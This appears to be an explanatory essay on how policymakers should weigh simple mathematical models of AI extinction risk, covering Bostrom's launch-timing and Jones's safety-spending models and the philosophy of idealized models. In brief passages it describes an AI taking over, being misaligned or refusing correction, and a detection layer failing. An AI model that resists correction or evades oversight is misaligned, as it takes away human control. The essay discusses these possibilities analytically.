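# When should policymakers act on toy models of AI risk?

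## What is a toy risk model, and what does it mean to give one policy weight?

A toy risk model is a simple mathematical model, often a single equation with a few adjustable numbers, that draws a conclusion about a danger from assumptions about it. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers use such models to estimate a catastrophe probability (the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster), to work out how much a government should pay to lower it, and to ask whether rival developers will cut corners on safety. Policymakers now encounter the results. In May 2026 the Australian minister Andrew Leigh cited an economist's model of AI risk in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that by September, estimates of extinction odds of 10%, 20% and higher had spread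 from AI researchers to lawmakers, investors and the general public.

One of the smallest examples comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In October 2026 he explained why he had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his fellow Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reports Tsimerman's view that AI safety needs all hands on deck. Gowers supported this view with a calculation that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

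That sum is a complete model, and it has the same parts as much larger ones:

expected lives saved = N × Δp = 8.2 billion × 0.001 = 8.2 million

The inputs are N, the number of people alive, and Δp, the drop in the probability of extinction. The equation multiplies them to give the output, the 8.2 million. Both inputs are parameters, meaning numbers a user can adjust without changing the equation. Censuses count people, so there is little reason to adjust N, but nobody has measured Δp, which Gowers introduced as a hypothetical.

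Even a model this small involves choices. It counts people now alive and gives no value to later generations. It has no dates, so it gives a catastrophe next year the same weight as one in 2090. The result also depends on how one reads "0.1%". The calculation is correct if the probability falls by a tenth of a percentage point, say from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians instead removed 0.1% of a 10% risk, the answer would be 820,000.

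### Toy models, simulations, estimates and scenarios

A toy model is a deliberately simple model that keeps a few factors and ignores the rest, even if that requires false assumptions. Philosophers of science use the term neutrally. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) describes such models as having few causal factors, idealizing heavily, and referring to some phenomenon in the world. Idealizing can mean leaving things out, as Gowers leaves out future generations, or distorting them, as economists do when they treat people as perfectly rational. Models vary by degree in both simplicity and idealization, so the category has no sharp border.

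Reutlinger and colleagues contrast toy models with a large simulation, the sociologist Peter Hedström's model of unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 in Stockholm between 1993 and 1997. It has 87,924 simulated people, whose ages, marital statuses and employment histories Hedström drew from demographic data. This detail makes it far more realistic than a toy model, but too complicated for almost anyone to understand as a whole. By contrast, a reader can check Gowers's sum in a minute and dispute each part of it.

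An expert's probability estimate is simple too, but it has no equations under it, so nobody can change an assumption and see how the answer changes. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture cites a survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, that advanced AI ends in extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes the same exercise with language models as the respondents. Such estimates also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. According to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the explanations these forecasters gave for their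 numbers did not rest on quantitative models.

A written scenario, by contrast, describes a mechanism but gives no quantities. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort stories of AI killing everyone by whether anyone intended it and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. They present the stories as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are.

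People do turn scenarios and estimates into models. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contains a proposal in which one group writes detailed catastrophe narratives and insurance underwriters then assign probabilities and losses to them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes straight to an equation:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The other two probabilities cover the ways a takeover can end in disaster, because the AI is badly aligned with human interests or will not accept correction. Each probability may be a guess, but the equation lets critics inspect how the answer follows from the guesses.

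### Expected values, distributions and Monte Carlo simulation

Gowers calculates an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. On his figures, the mathematicians' work has a one in a thousand chance of saving 8.2 billion people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value is 8.2 million people saved, although neither outcome saves that number. Expected values are a good guide to a long run of similar bets, but people disagree about how far to trust them for a single enormous one.

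The 0.1% in the calculation is a point estimate, a single value used for an uncertain quantity. A probability distribution gives the values that quantity might take and how likely each is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the mathematicians make no difference and a 10% chance that they cut the risk by a full percentage point. The average cut is still 0.1 percentage points and the expected number of lives saved is still 8.2 million, but the effort will most likely have no effect.

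When several parameters are uncertain, the possible combinations multiply, so researchers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the equations, and repeats this thousands of times. The outputs show which answers are common and which are rare. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this kind of analysis in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) to study why humans see no alien civilizations. When they replaced point estimates with distributions, an empty galaxy became quite plausible.

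Bates applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates took a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six steps in sequence, and asked 42 people for the probability of each step. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six. About half the runs came out below 3%, around one in twenty came out at 50% or more, and the geometric mean (a kind of average that low values pull down strongly) was 1.6%. Many runs came out low because a product of probabilities can't be higher than the lowest of them. For example, if one step is certain, four are at 60% and one is at 10%, the chance of catastrophe is about 1.3%.

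Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is easy to misread as a tenfold drop in expected loss. Expected-value calculations use the simple mean of the simulated runs, which stayed roughly where it had been before. The simulation shows that a community with these opinions should expect either a rather safe world or a very dangerous one, with less in between than a single figure suggests.

### Possibility, direction and number

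People ask three different things of toy models, and the evidence they need differs in each case.

The least demanding purpose is to show that something is possible. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid, and each agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the grid divides into separate blocks, although no agent wanted a segregated city. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that this explains how segregation could arise without strongly racist attitudes, but leaves open whether it arose that way in Chicago. For this purpose false assumptions do little harm. Schelling's agents know the colour of all their neighbours and have no incomes, yet the model refutes the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice. A model used this way needs sound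 logic and assumptions that are not absurd.

A model can also show whether a factor raises or lowers risk. In his lecture, Leigh assumed, without using numbers, that the probability of extinction rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the stock of defensive capacity. Firms and states gain profit or advantage from raising A, while much of the benefit of D goes to rivals and to people not yet born, so he concluded that markets left alone will produce too little D. This conclusion holds for any numbers that keep the signs of these effects, so measuring A and D precisely would add little. But it needs a reason to think that no omitted factor reverses a sign. Leigh's own chapter on engineered pandemics describes one factor that might. Faster DNA synthesis helps both medical research and malicious experiments, so some spending on defence also raises A.

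Producing a number is the most demanding use of a toy model. Leigh cited the economist Charles Jones, whose model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk in some calibrations and over 8% in another. Such figures are reliable only if both the inputs and the equations are. Estimates of asteroid risk have adequate support because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI has neither the record of past events nor the physics needed for such extrapolation. Reutlinger and colleagues argue more broadly that most toy models are ill suited to precise quantitative prediction.

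Two kinds of uncertainty can make a model's numbers wrong. Parametric uncertainty is not knowing the right values to put into the model's equations, taking the equations as given. Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether the equations are right or include the factors that matter.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, changes both the parameters and the structure of a model by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. In their model, four layers protect humanity: science stalls before AI becomes extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems turn out to have safe goals, or people detect and disable the ones that do not. Someone with no idea how likely these are might give each layer an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, so the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Grossi raises the last layer's chance of failing to 75%, because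 the best tool for overseeing powerful AI would probably be other AI, which is no help if alignment has already failed. Changing this parameter raises the total to 9.4%. Adding a fifth layer to the original model, for survival stories that nobody has thought of, changes the structure. With every layer at even odds, the total falls to 3.1%, or to 0.39% if the fifth layer turns out to contain four separate stories.

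### Four steps of policy weight

Policy weight is how much a model's conclusion should influence a decision. It varies by degree, and a four-step scale distinguishes the cases that matter.

| Step | What a government might do | What it loses if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ask for briefings, hold a hearing | Officials' time |
| Research or monitoring | Fund safety studies, collect incident reports | A budget line |
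| Reversible rules | Require testing before release, with an expiry date | Compliance costs until repeal |
| Costly or irreversible action | Halt AI development, ban open releases of models | Benefits that repeal may not bring back |

Paying attention to a risk takes little effort, so a model that shows only that an outcome is possible can justify attention if the outcome is bad enough. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states the rule that people in hazardous trades follow: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Justifying research takes a little more, chiefly a reason to think that the answer would change a decision. Bates, whose simulation pointed towards low risk, still wanted funders to spend significantly more on finding out whether this is a high-risk or a low-risk world, and warned against making irrevocable decisions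 based on the analysis.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments setting rules should prefer policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented under the essay that policies should also hold up if the risk is high. That seems right, and the added condition rules out more policies.

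The essay is strictest about the top step. Limits on open models burden the people and companies that benefit from those models, and a government owes them a justification it can explain. A forecaster's guess does not provide one. This is a strong point about legitimacy, but it considers only the harm of acting. Leigh would reply that extinction leaves no chance to learn from failure and try again, so if the toy models are right, waiting is irreversible too.

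Gowers's calculation easily supports the second step. Even if Δp were a thousand times smaller, the expected gain would be 8,200 lives, which is well worth some mathematicians' working time, provided their work does not accidentally raise the risk. A halt to AI development would mean giving up far more, possibly including lives that AI-driven medicine would have saved. Whether a halt is justified depends on the size of Δp, the one number in the calculation that nobody has measured.

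## What do toy models say about how much AI risk to accept, or to pay to avoid?

Gowers's calculation shows how many lives a small cut in extinction risk is worth, but not what a government should give up to get one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Charles Jones, the economist whom Leigh cited, have built toy models of that trade-off. Bostrom's models and an earlier one by Jones produce a cut-off risk, the probability of catastrophe below which developing or deploying the AI is worthwhile on the model's assumptions. A later model by Jones produces a budget for reducing the risk.

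### Launch now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the fact that about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model needs three numbers. People alive today have on average about 40 years left, which is world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If a superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes, it cures ageing, and everyone then dies at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate the average remaining life is 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. The last number is x, the probability that launching the superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life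 expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The general version lets life after AI be better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. A constant death rate m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x)q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

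x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

If life afterwards is twice as good, the cut-off rises to 98.6%. The high figures come almost entirely from the ratio of 1,400 years to 40. If ageing proves hard to treat and life after AI averages only 60 years, the cut-off is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom later wrote that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy goes up even at quite high levels of risk. The model still refutes the claim that any sizeable risk must shorten the expected lives of people now alive. This is a possibility result, like Schelling's about segregation, so it doesn't need a precise value for the gain.

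### How long to wait

A government can also wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model the catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls each year by a fixed fraction g of what remains. With 10% progress a year, for example, a risk of 20% falls to 18% and then to 16.2%. Meanwhile people keep dying at the old rate, m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If the launch comes after t years, expected remaining life is

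E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

where r = −ln(1 − g) turns the yearly rate of progress into a continuous one. The term before the plus sign counts the years people live while waiting. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best launch date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

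This is the same as launching once the catastrophe probability has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Waiting another year gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but lowers the risk by a fraction of its current level. When the risk is high, that reduction is worth more than the lives lost by waiting. The reduction shrinks as the risk falls, and eventually it is worth less than those lives. If there is no safety progress, r is zero and the threshold is 97%, as in the simple model.

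| Yearly safety progress | Risk at which to launch | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The delays are Bostrom's, and the launch thresholds follow from his formula. Long waits are best only when the risk starts high and research makes steady but modest progress. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a reader who recoded the model found an error in one cell of Bostrom's table. The delay for a 95% risk and 1% progress should be 31.4 years, not 14.3, which matches the formula.

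Another reader in that discussion objected that 1,400 years looked arbitrary, as if Bostrom had picked it to get some variety into the tables, and that a million years would make immediate launch the answer for all but extreme inputs. But in the timing model, raising 1,400 to a million only moves the launch threshold at 10% progress from 18.6% to 19.2%. Lowering it to 60 years has a much larger effect: the threshold drops to 6.4%, and the best delay when the risk starts at 20% grows from eight months to nearly 11 years. Global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs together, can rank their influence more systematically.

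The constant death rate is more doubtful. At 2.5% a year, about 205 million people would die in the first year of waiting. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, because most people alive are not yet old. If that lower rate held throughout the wait, the launch threshold at 10% progress would fall to about 6%, and the best delay starting from a 20% risk would grow from eight months to about 11 years.

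Bostrom then adds preferences about time and quality of life. Discounting counts a year of life for less the further off it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 and 40 years about 18, so the cut-off in the simple model falls from 97% to 44%. With a 50% risk and 1% yearly progress, the best launch date moves from now to 29 years away. If life after AI is twice as good, the cut-off rises to 72% and launching now is best again. If the gap in quality is large enough, discounting even favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better years sooner. But no gap is large enough to justify launching immediately at every risk. With 10% yearly progress and 3% discounting, waiting is best whenever the risk is above 34%, because a short wait raises the chance of getting those better years at all.

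People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When Bostrom models this with a curve fitted to studies of how patients value extra years, the delays before launch get somewhat longer. With 10% progress, a risk that starts at 50% is still about 21% at the best launch date.

The most elaborate versions assume that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year, then slowly. The best pause is then 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from these versions, and means reaching the capability quickly, then pausing before full deployment. The advice to hurry depends on the assumed burst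 of progress, for which he gives reasons but no data.

### Counting only the people now alive

All of these results depend on whose lives count. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, gives the slogan of the person-affecting view, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The view appeals to people who think that ethics should help people rather than produce more of them. It also promises to avoid a notorious result of classical utilitarianism, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one, though Arrhenius notes that the view has met severe criticism. Bostrom applies a narrow form that counts only the interests of people who already exist. On the rival impersonal view, extinction also destroys the value of every later generation.

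On the impersonal view, deaths while waiting are small beside the loss of all future people, so the main danger of delay is that something else, such as a war or a pandemic, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is, for illustration, 0.1% a year, then under Bostrom's own equation with 10% safety progress, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen below 1%, rather than 18.6%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years instead of eight months. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs AI risk against these other dangers and concludes that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish actors should accept more.

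The LessWrong critics focused on this choice. One argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to bet everything on a faint hope of immortality. The reader who recoded the model supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, this moved the launch from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the probability of catastrophe at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. The sacrifice is harsher than "10%" suggests, because at the model's death rate a quarter of people now alive would die before the launch. Still, the result shows that the case for a quick launch weakens sharply if people care even moderately about future generations.

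In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as only a calculation. Häggström also objects that the model counts people's well-being but not what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent. The surgery comparison hides this problem, since a surgical patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life.

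Bostrom replied to critics on LessWrong that he could hardly have put the assumption that only existing people count further up front than the title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". He added that the person-affecting view is not his considered position, but that it is worth working out what one part of a mixed morality implies. His reply rebuts the charge of concealment but not the complaint about presentation, because the surgery comparison in the abstract and conclusion omits the condition "if only existing people count", and those are the sentences policymakers are likely to hear.

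In a footnote, Bostrom allows the catastrophe probability to stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter pointed out that, under the simple model, it would then be worth killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that he had never meant 97% as an acceptable risk. The simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at risks up to that level, and it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years, which later versions partly address. He also saw moral differences between letting technology advance and running a lottery that kills people. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means nobody should cite 97% as a policy standard.

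### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones had asked a similar question about wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the model from that paper alongside Jones's later one in conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025). In the 2024 model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. The problem is to choose how many years to use it.

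The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here that is 10%/1%, or 10 years. A year of life is now worth about six years of consumption, or roughly $250,000. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being and they lose more by dying, so the value of a year of life rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10 years of consumption.

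How fast the ratio climbs depends on the curvature of utility, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio is then 6 + 0.1T after T years, so it reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. At θ = 2, well-being has an upper limit, and the ratio reaches 10 after only four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4.4%. At θ = 3, the accepted risk is 2.4%.

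All three cases have the same growth rate and the same danger. The accepted risk ranges from one in three to about one in forty because the cases make different assumptions about how much a rich person gains from becoming richer. No measurement of AI systems could settle which assumption is right.

Jones also found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates. Economists usually model extra years of life as keeping their value much longer than extra consumption, which soon stops mattering much. Bostrom's cut-offs are high for the same reason.

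### What is it worth paying?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

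Jones converts risk into money using the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use about that figure when they write safety rules. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that comes to 5–10% of income a year, provided the money removes the risk.

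It might not, so Jones builds a model in which spending lowers the risk with diminishing returns. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and then either dies in a catastrophe or lives on. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. The fuller version replaces the single effectiveness figure with assumptions about how much of the risk money can remove and how fast. Jones ran a Monte Carlo simulation over these ranges, treating every value in a range as equally likely:

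| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

The best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year at the baseline and 8.3% with half the risk. The average best budget over the simulations is above 8%, and spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of them. In the exceptions, the risk is low and the spending does little good. These figures leave out the welfare of future generations, which would raise them. But a government that doesn't know which simulation is closest to the truth must choose a single budget, and the best single budget need not equal the average of the best budgets.

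Checking the baseline by hand reveals a more serious problem. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. On Jones's assumptions, it lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. After discounting and ten years of ageing, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth 0.4 years of GDP. The supposedly optimal budget therefore costs nearly four times as much as the risk reduction is worth. The March 2025 draft appears to count only one year of lost consumption as the cost of ten years of spending.

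If the loss counts in all ten years, the best budget at a 1% risk is zero, and Jones's budgets are the best choice only at ten times the risk. The best budget is then 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Risks of 5% and 10% are the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Leigh cited, so heavy spending would remain justified for a government that believes the researchers. It would not be justified at the 0–2% risks that Jones chose to be conservative, unless the spending is unusually effective.

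Lashkari praises the paper as bold and transparent but disputes several of its premises. Covid killed identifiable people and the cost of the response was clear, whereas AI risk is more speculative and it is less obvious what the money would buy. Climate change may be a closer parallel, with more predictable trends and more concrete disasters, and the United States spends only about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on it. Lashkari also questions the effectiveness figure of 0.01, which implies about $1,000 per person, while the baseline calibration implies nearly $14,000. The two amounts differ because they rest on different assumptions about how well the money would work, which nobody has measured.

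Lashkari also lists biases that could distort the expert surveys, such as framing and overconfidence, and quotes critics who think people already worried about extinction designed the questions. Other objections concern the structure of Jones's model. Jones assumes a known probability, but a cautious government might plan for the worst of several plausible ones. He has the government decide once, although it will learn more about the danger as AI develops. He also treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, while most actual proposals for reducing the risk affect both.

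### Why the advice differs

Bostrom and Jones both add up expected well-being, value extra years of life and, in their main results, ignore future generations. Their advice differs because Bostrom compares the danger of AI with the deaths that AI might prevent, while Jones, in his 2025 model, compares it with consumption. In Bostrom's model, a year of delay means losing lives that AI might have saved, but Jones assumes that AI arrives on schedule whatever the government spends, so safety costs only money.

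A government could therefore follow both, by paying for safety research and launching when the risk has fallen far enough. The two also support each other, because if spending raised safety progress from 1% to 10% a year, Bostrom's launch threshold would fall from 69% to 19%.

The conflict appears when the safety measure is a delay, such as a pause or a slow licensing process. Jones's 2025 model cannot assess a pause because it does not include any benefit from AI that a pause would postpone. Bostrom's model can assess one, but it treats the launch date as one decision-maker's choice and leaves out competing developers. He warns that a real pause could drive work underground or into the military, or become a permanent ban, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

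Giving weight to future generations would bring the two models' results closer together. Jones's budget would rise and Bostrom's accepted risk would fall, so both results would be more cautious than the published figures. How much more cautious depends on how much future generations matter, a moral judgement that can't be derived from either model.

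## How can a model with false assumptions support a conclusion about the world?

Bostrom and Jones both use assumptions they know are false. In Bostrom's simplest model, everyone faces the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age, and in Jones's 2025 model, one typical person chooses the safety budget for a whole country. An argument with a false premise doesn't support its conclusion, yet people still think they learn something from models like these. Most of the work on this puzzle comes from economics, where theorists have based policy advice on toy models for decades.

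### Approximations and caricatures

In *Economic Models* (1978), the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian describe a model as a story with an exact structure, a set of equations plus an account of what the symbols stand for. A general theory of the firm isn't about any particular firm, so it is neither true nor false. Once someone applies it to General Motors, its assumptions become claims about General Motors, and most of them are false.

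A model's false assumptions are often close enough to the truth to support a conclusion. Physicists can ignore the air when they calculate how fast a compact ball falls from a roof, but not when they do the same for a feather. Gibbard and Varian state the general condition in terms of the error, ε, that a user can accept in the conclusion. The user claims that the assumptions are within some distance δ of the truth, and that whenever they are that close, the conclusion is within ε. A mathematical proof in the model covers only the case where the assumptions hold exactly, so the claim about δ is a hypothesis about the world and needs its own evidence.

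The economist Milton Friedman held that people should judge a theory by its predictions rather than the realism of its assumptions. Gibbard and Varian reply that economists often use models to predict what would happen in a new situation. Trusting such an extrapolation requires believing that accurate assumptions tend to produce accurate conclusions. AI catastrophe is an extreme case, because there have been none to compare with a model's output.

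Some models distort reality on purpose to bring out one feature of it, instead of trying to approximate it. Gibbard and Varian call these caricatures. In the economist Michael Spence's model of education, a degree teaches nothing that makes a worker more productive. Employers still pay graduates more, because the people who can finish a degree are also the ones who do the job well. Spence didn't think college was useless, but he left out its usefulness to see the effect of a degree purely as a signal of ability, which a more realistic model might have hidden.

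A caricature can support a conclusion about the world, on this account, if the conclusion does not depend on how the modeller drew the caricature. The way to check is to distort the same thing differently and see whether the result survives. Economists who assume that firms maximize profit perfectly get much the same long-run behaviour from an industry as those who assume that firms blunder and the worst ones go out of business. (How far such agreement counts as evidence is disputed.)

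### Schelling's city

Schelling's segregation model, in which agents with a mild preference for neighbours of their own kind sort themselves into separate blocks, is a good test case for this question. In his 1978 book, Schelling invited readers to try it with pennies and dimes on an 8 × 8 board, moving each coin that has too few neighbours of its own kind to the nearest empty square that suits it. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) reports that a computer version produced the same pattern.

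Schelling's model does well as a caricature. Nothing in the mechanism depends on square plots, and Sugden is fairly confident that triangles or hexagons would give the same result. In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* (2007), the economists Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend made a more drastic change. They gave every agent a strict preference for a perfectly mixed neighbourhood and found that segregation could still emerge.

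But Sugden overstates the conclusion when he writes that segregation appears whatever share of unlike neighbours people will tolerate, as long as it is below 100%. If people tolerate up to 90%, a person with eight neighbours moves only if all eight are of the other colour. On a large, nearly full board with the two colours scattered at random in equal numbers, the chance of that is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, so almost nobody moves and the board stays mixed. Moderate preferences can produce sharp segregation, but very weak ones do not. Sugden also suggests that the extent of segregation in real cities may not depend on how strong people's preferences are. A city government that believed this might give up on programmes to encourage tolerance because of a result that the model doesn't produce.

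### Credible worlds

Sugden's main objection to the caricature account is that we learn only about models when we compare one caricature with another. Someone who finds that square and hexagonal boards behave alike still needs a reason to think that Norwich behaves like either of them. Schelling also invented his checkerboard city rather than simplifying a real one like Norwich, since removing features from Norwich could never leave a grid of identical squares.

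Sugden thinks that people can learn from imaginary cities as they do from real ones. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. An imaginary city can add to this evidence if it is credible, meaning that it could exist given what people know about how the world works. Sugden compares such a model to a realistic novel, whose events never happened but whose characters behave as such people would. The model's assumptions must fit together, so it shouldn't make people highly rational in one market and irrational in another without a reason. They must also fit what is known about causes. Arbitrary details do no harm, just as a novelist has to give a character some name and home town.

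Sugden's other example is the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Sellers know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price p, owners offer only cars worth p or less to them, and on Akerlof's assumptions these are worth p/2 on average. Buyers value any car 50% more than its owner does, so the average car on offer is worth 3p/4 to them. This is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody trades. Real used cars do sell, so the literal result is false. Readers instead conclude that good cars tend to leave the market when buyers can't judge quality, and they accept this because they can imagine a market like Akerlof's.

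Applied to Schelling, the reasoning has four steps:

1. In the model, mild preferences cause segregation.
2. Real people have mild preferences of this kind.
3. Real cities are segregated.
4. So there is reason to think that these preferences cause the segregation of real cities.

All three premises can be true and the conclusion still wrong, because something else may produce the same pattern. In the twentieth century, many American property deeds barred sales to Black buyers, and federal mortgage rules steered loans away from Black neighbourhoods. An imaginary city with those rules, whose residents had no preferences about their neighbours, would be just as credible and just as segregated. Because both explanations are credible, we need historical evidence to decide between preferences and rules. Schelling's model does support a warning that abolishing the rules might not be enough to mix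 the neighbourhoods.

The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott raise a related objection in *Progress in Economics*. They point out that people must judge credibility by what they already know, so the judgement cannot take them far beyond it. It can help them decide which hypotheses to consider, but it doesn't show that a hypothesis is a reliable basis for policy. People have little background knowledge about AI more capable than any human, so a story about an AI takeover may seem obvious to one informed reader and absurd to another. Sugden's account offers no way to settle the disagreement.

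### Results that belong to their assumptions

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2007) argues in *The vanity of rigour in economics* that economists who use false assumptions to isolate one cause are no more at fault than Galileo, who rolled balls down a plane made as smooth as possible. Reducing friction let him see one cause at work. But other false assumptions can be thoroughly misleading, and contemporary economic theory makes them hard to avoid.

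Economist Christopher Pissarides's model of unemployment illustrates the difficulty. In the model, people lose skills while out of work, so employers create fewer jobs and unemployment stays high. Pissarides wanted to show that the chance of finding a job this year depends on last year's chance if workers lose skills, but not if they keep them. Cartwright (2002), in *The limits of causal order, from economics to physics*, lists 16 assumptions behind the result. For example, there are two generations of equal size, each of which looks for work exactly twice. Every job lasts one period, unemployed people have no income, and the number of matches between workers and jobs follows a function with several prescribed mathematical properties. The result may not follow if these assumptions change.

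Cartwright traces this to a difference between economics and physics. Physicists have concepts such as force that stand in exact relations to one another, so they can derive a lot from a few principles. The concepts of economics, such as employment and wages, are close to everyday life but imply little by themselves. To prove anything, economists have to add structural assumptions and hope that their conclusions don't depend on them.

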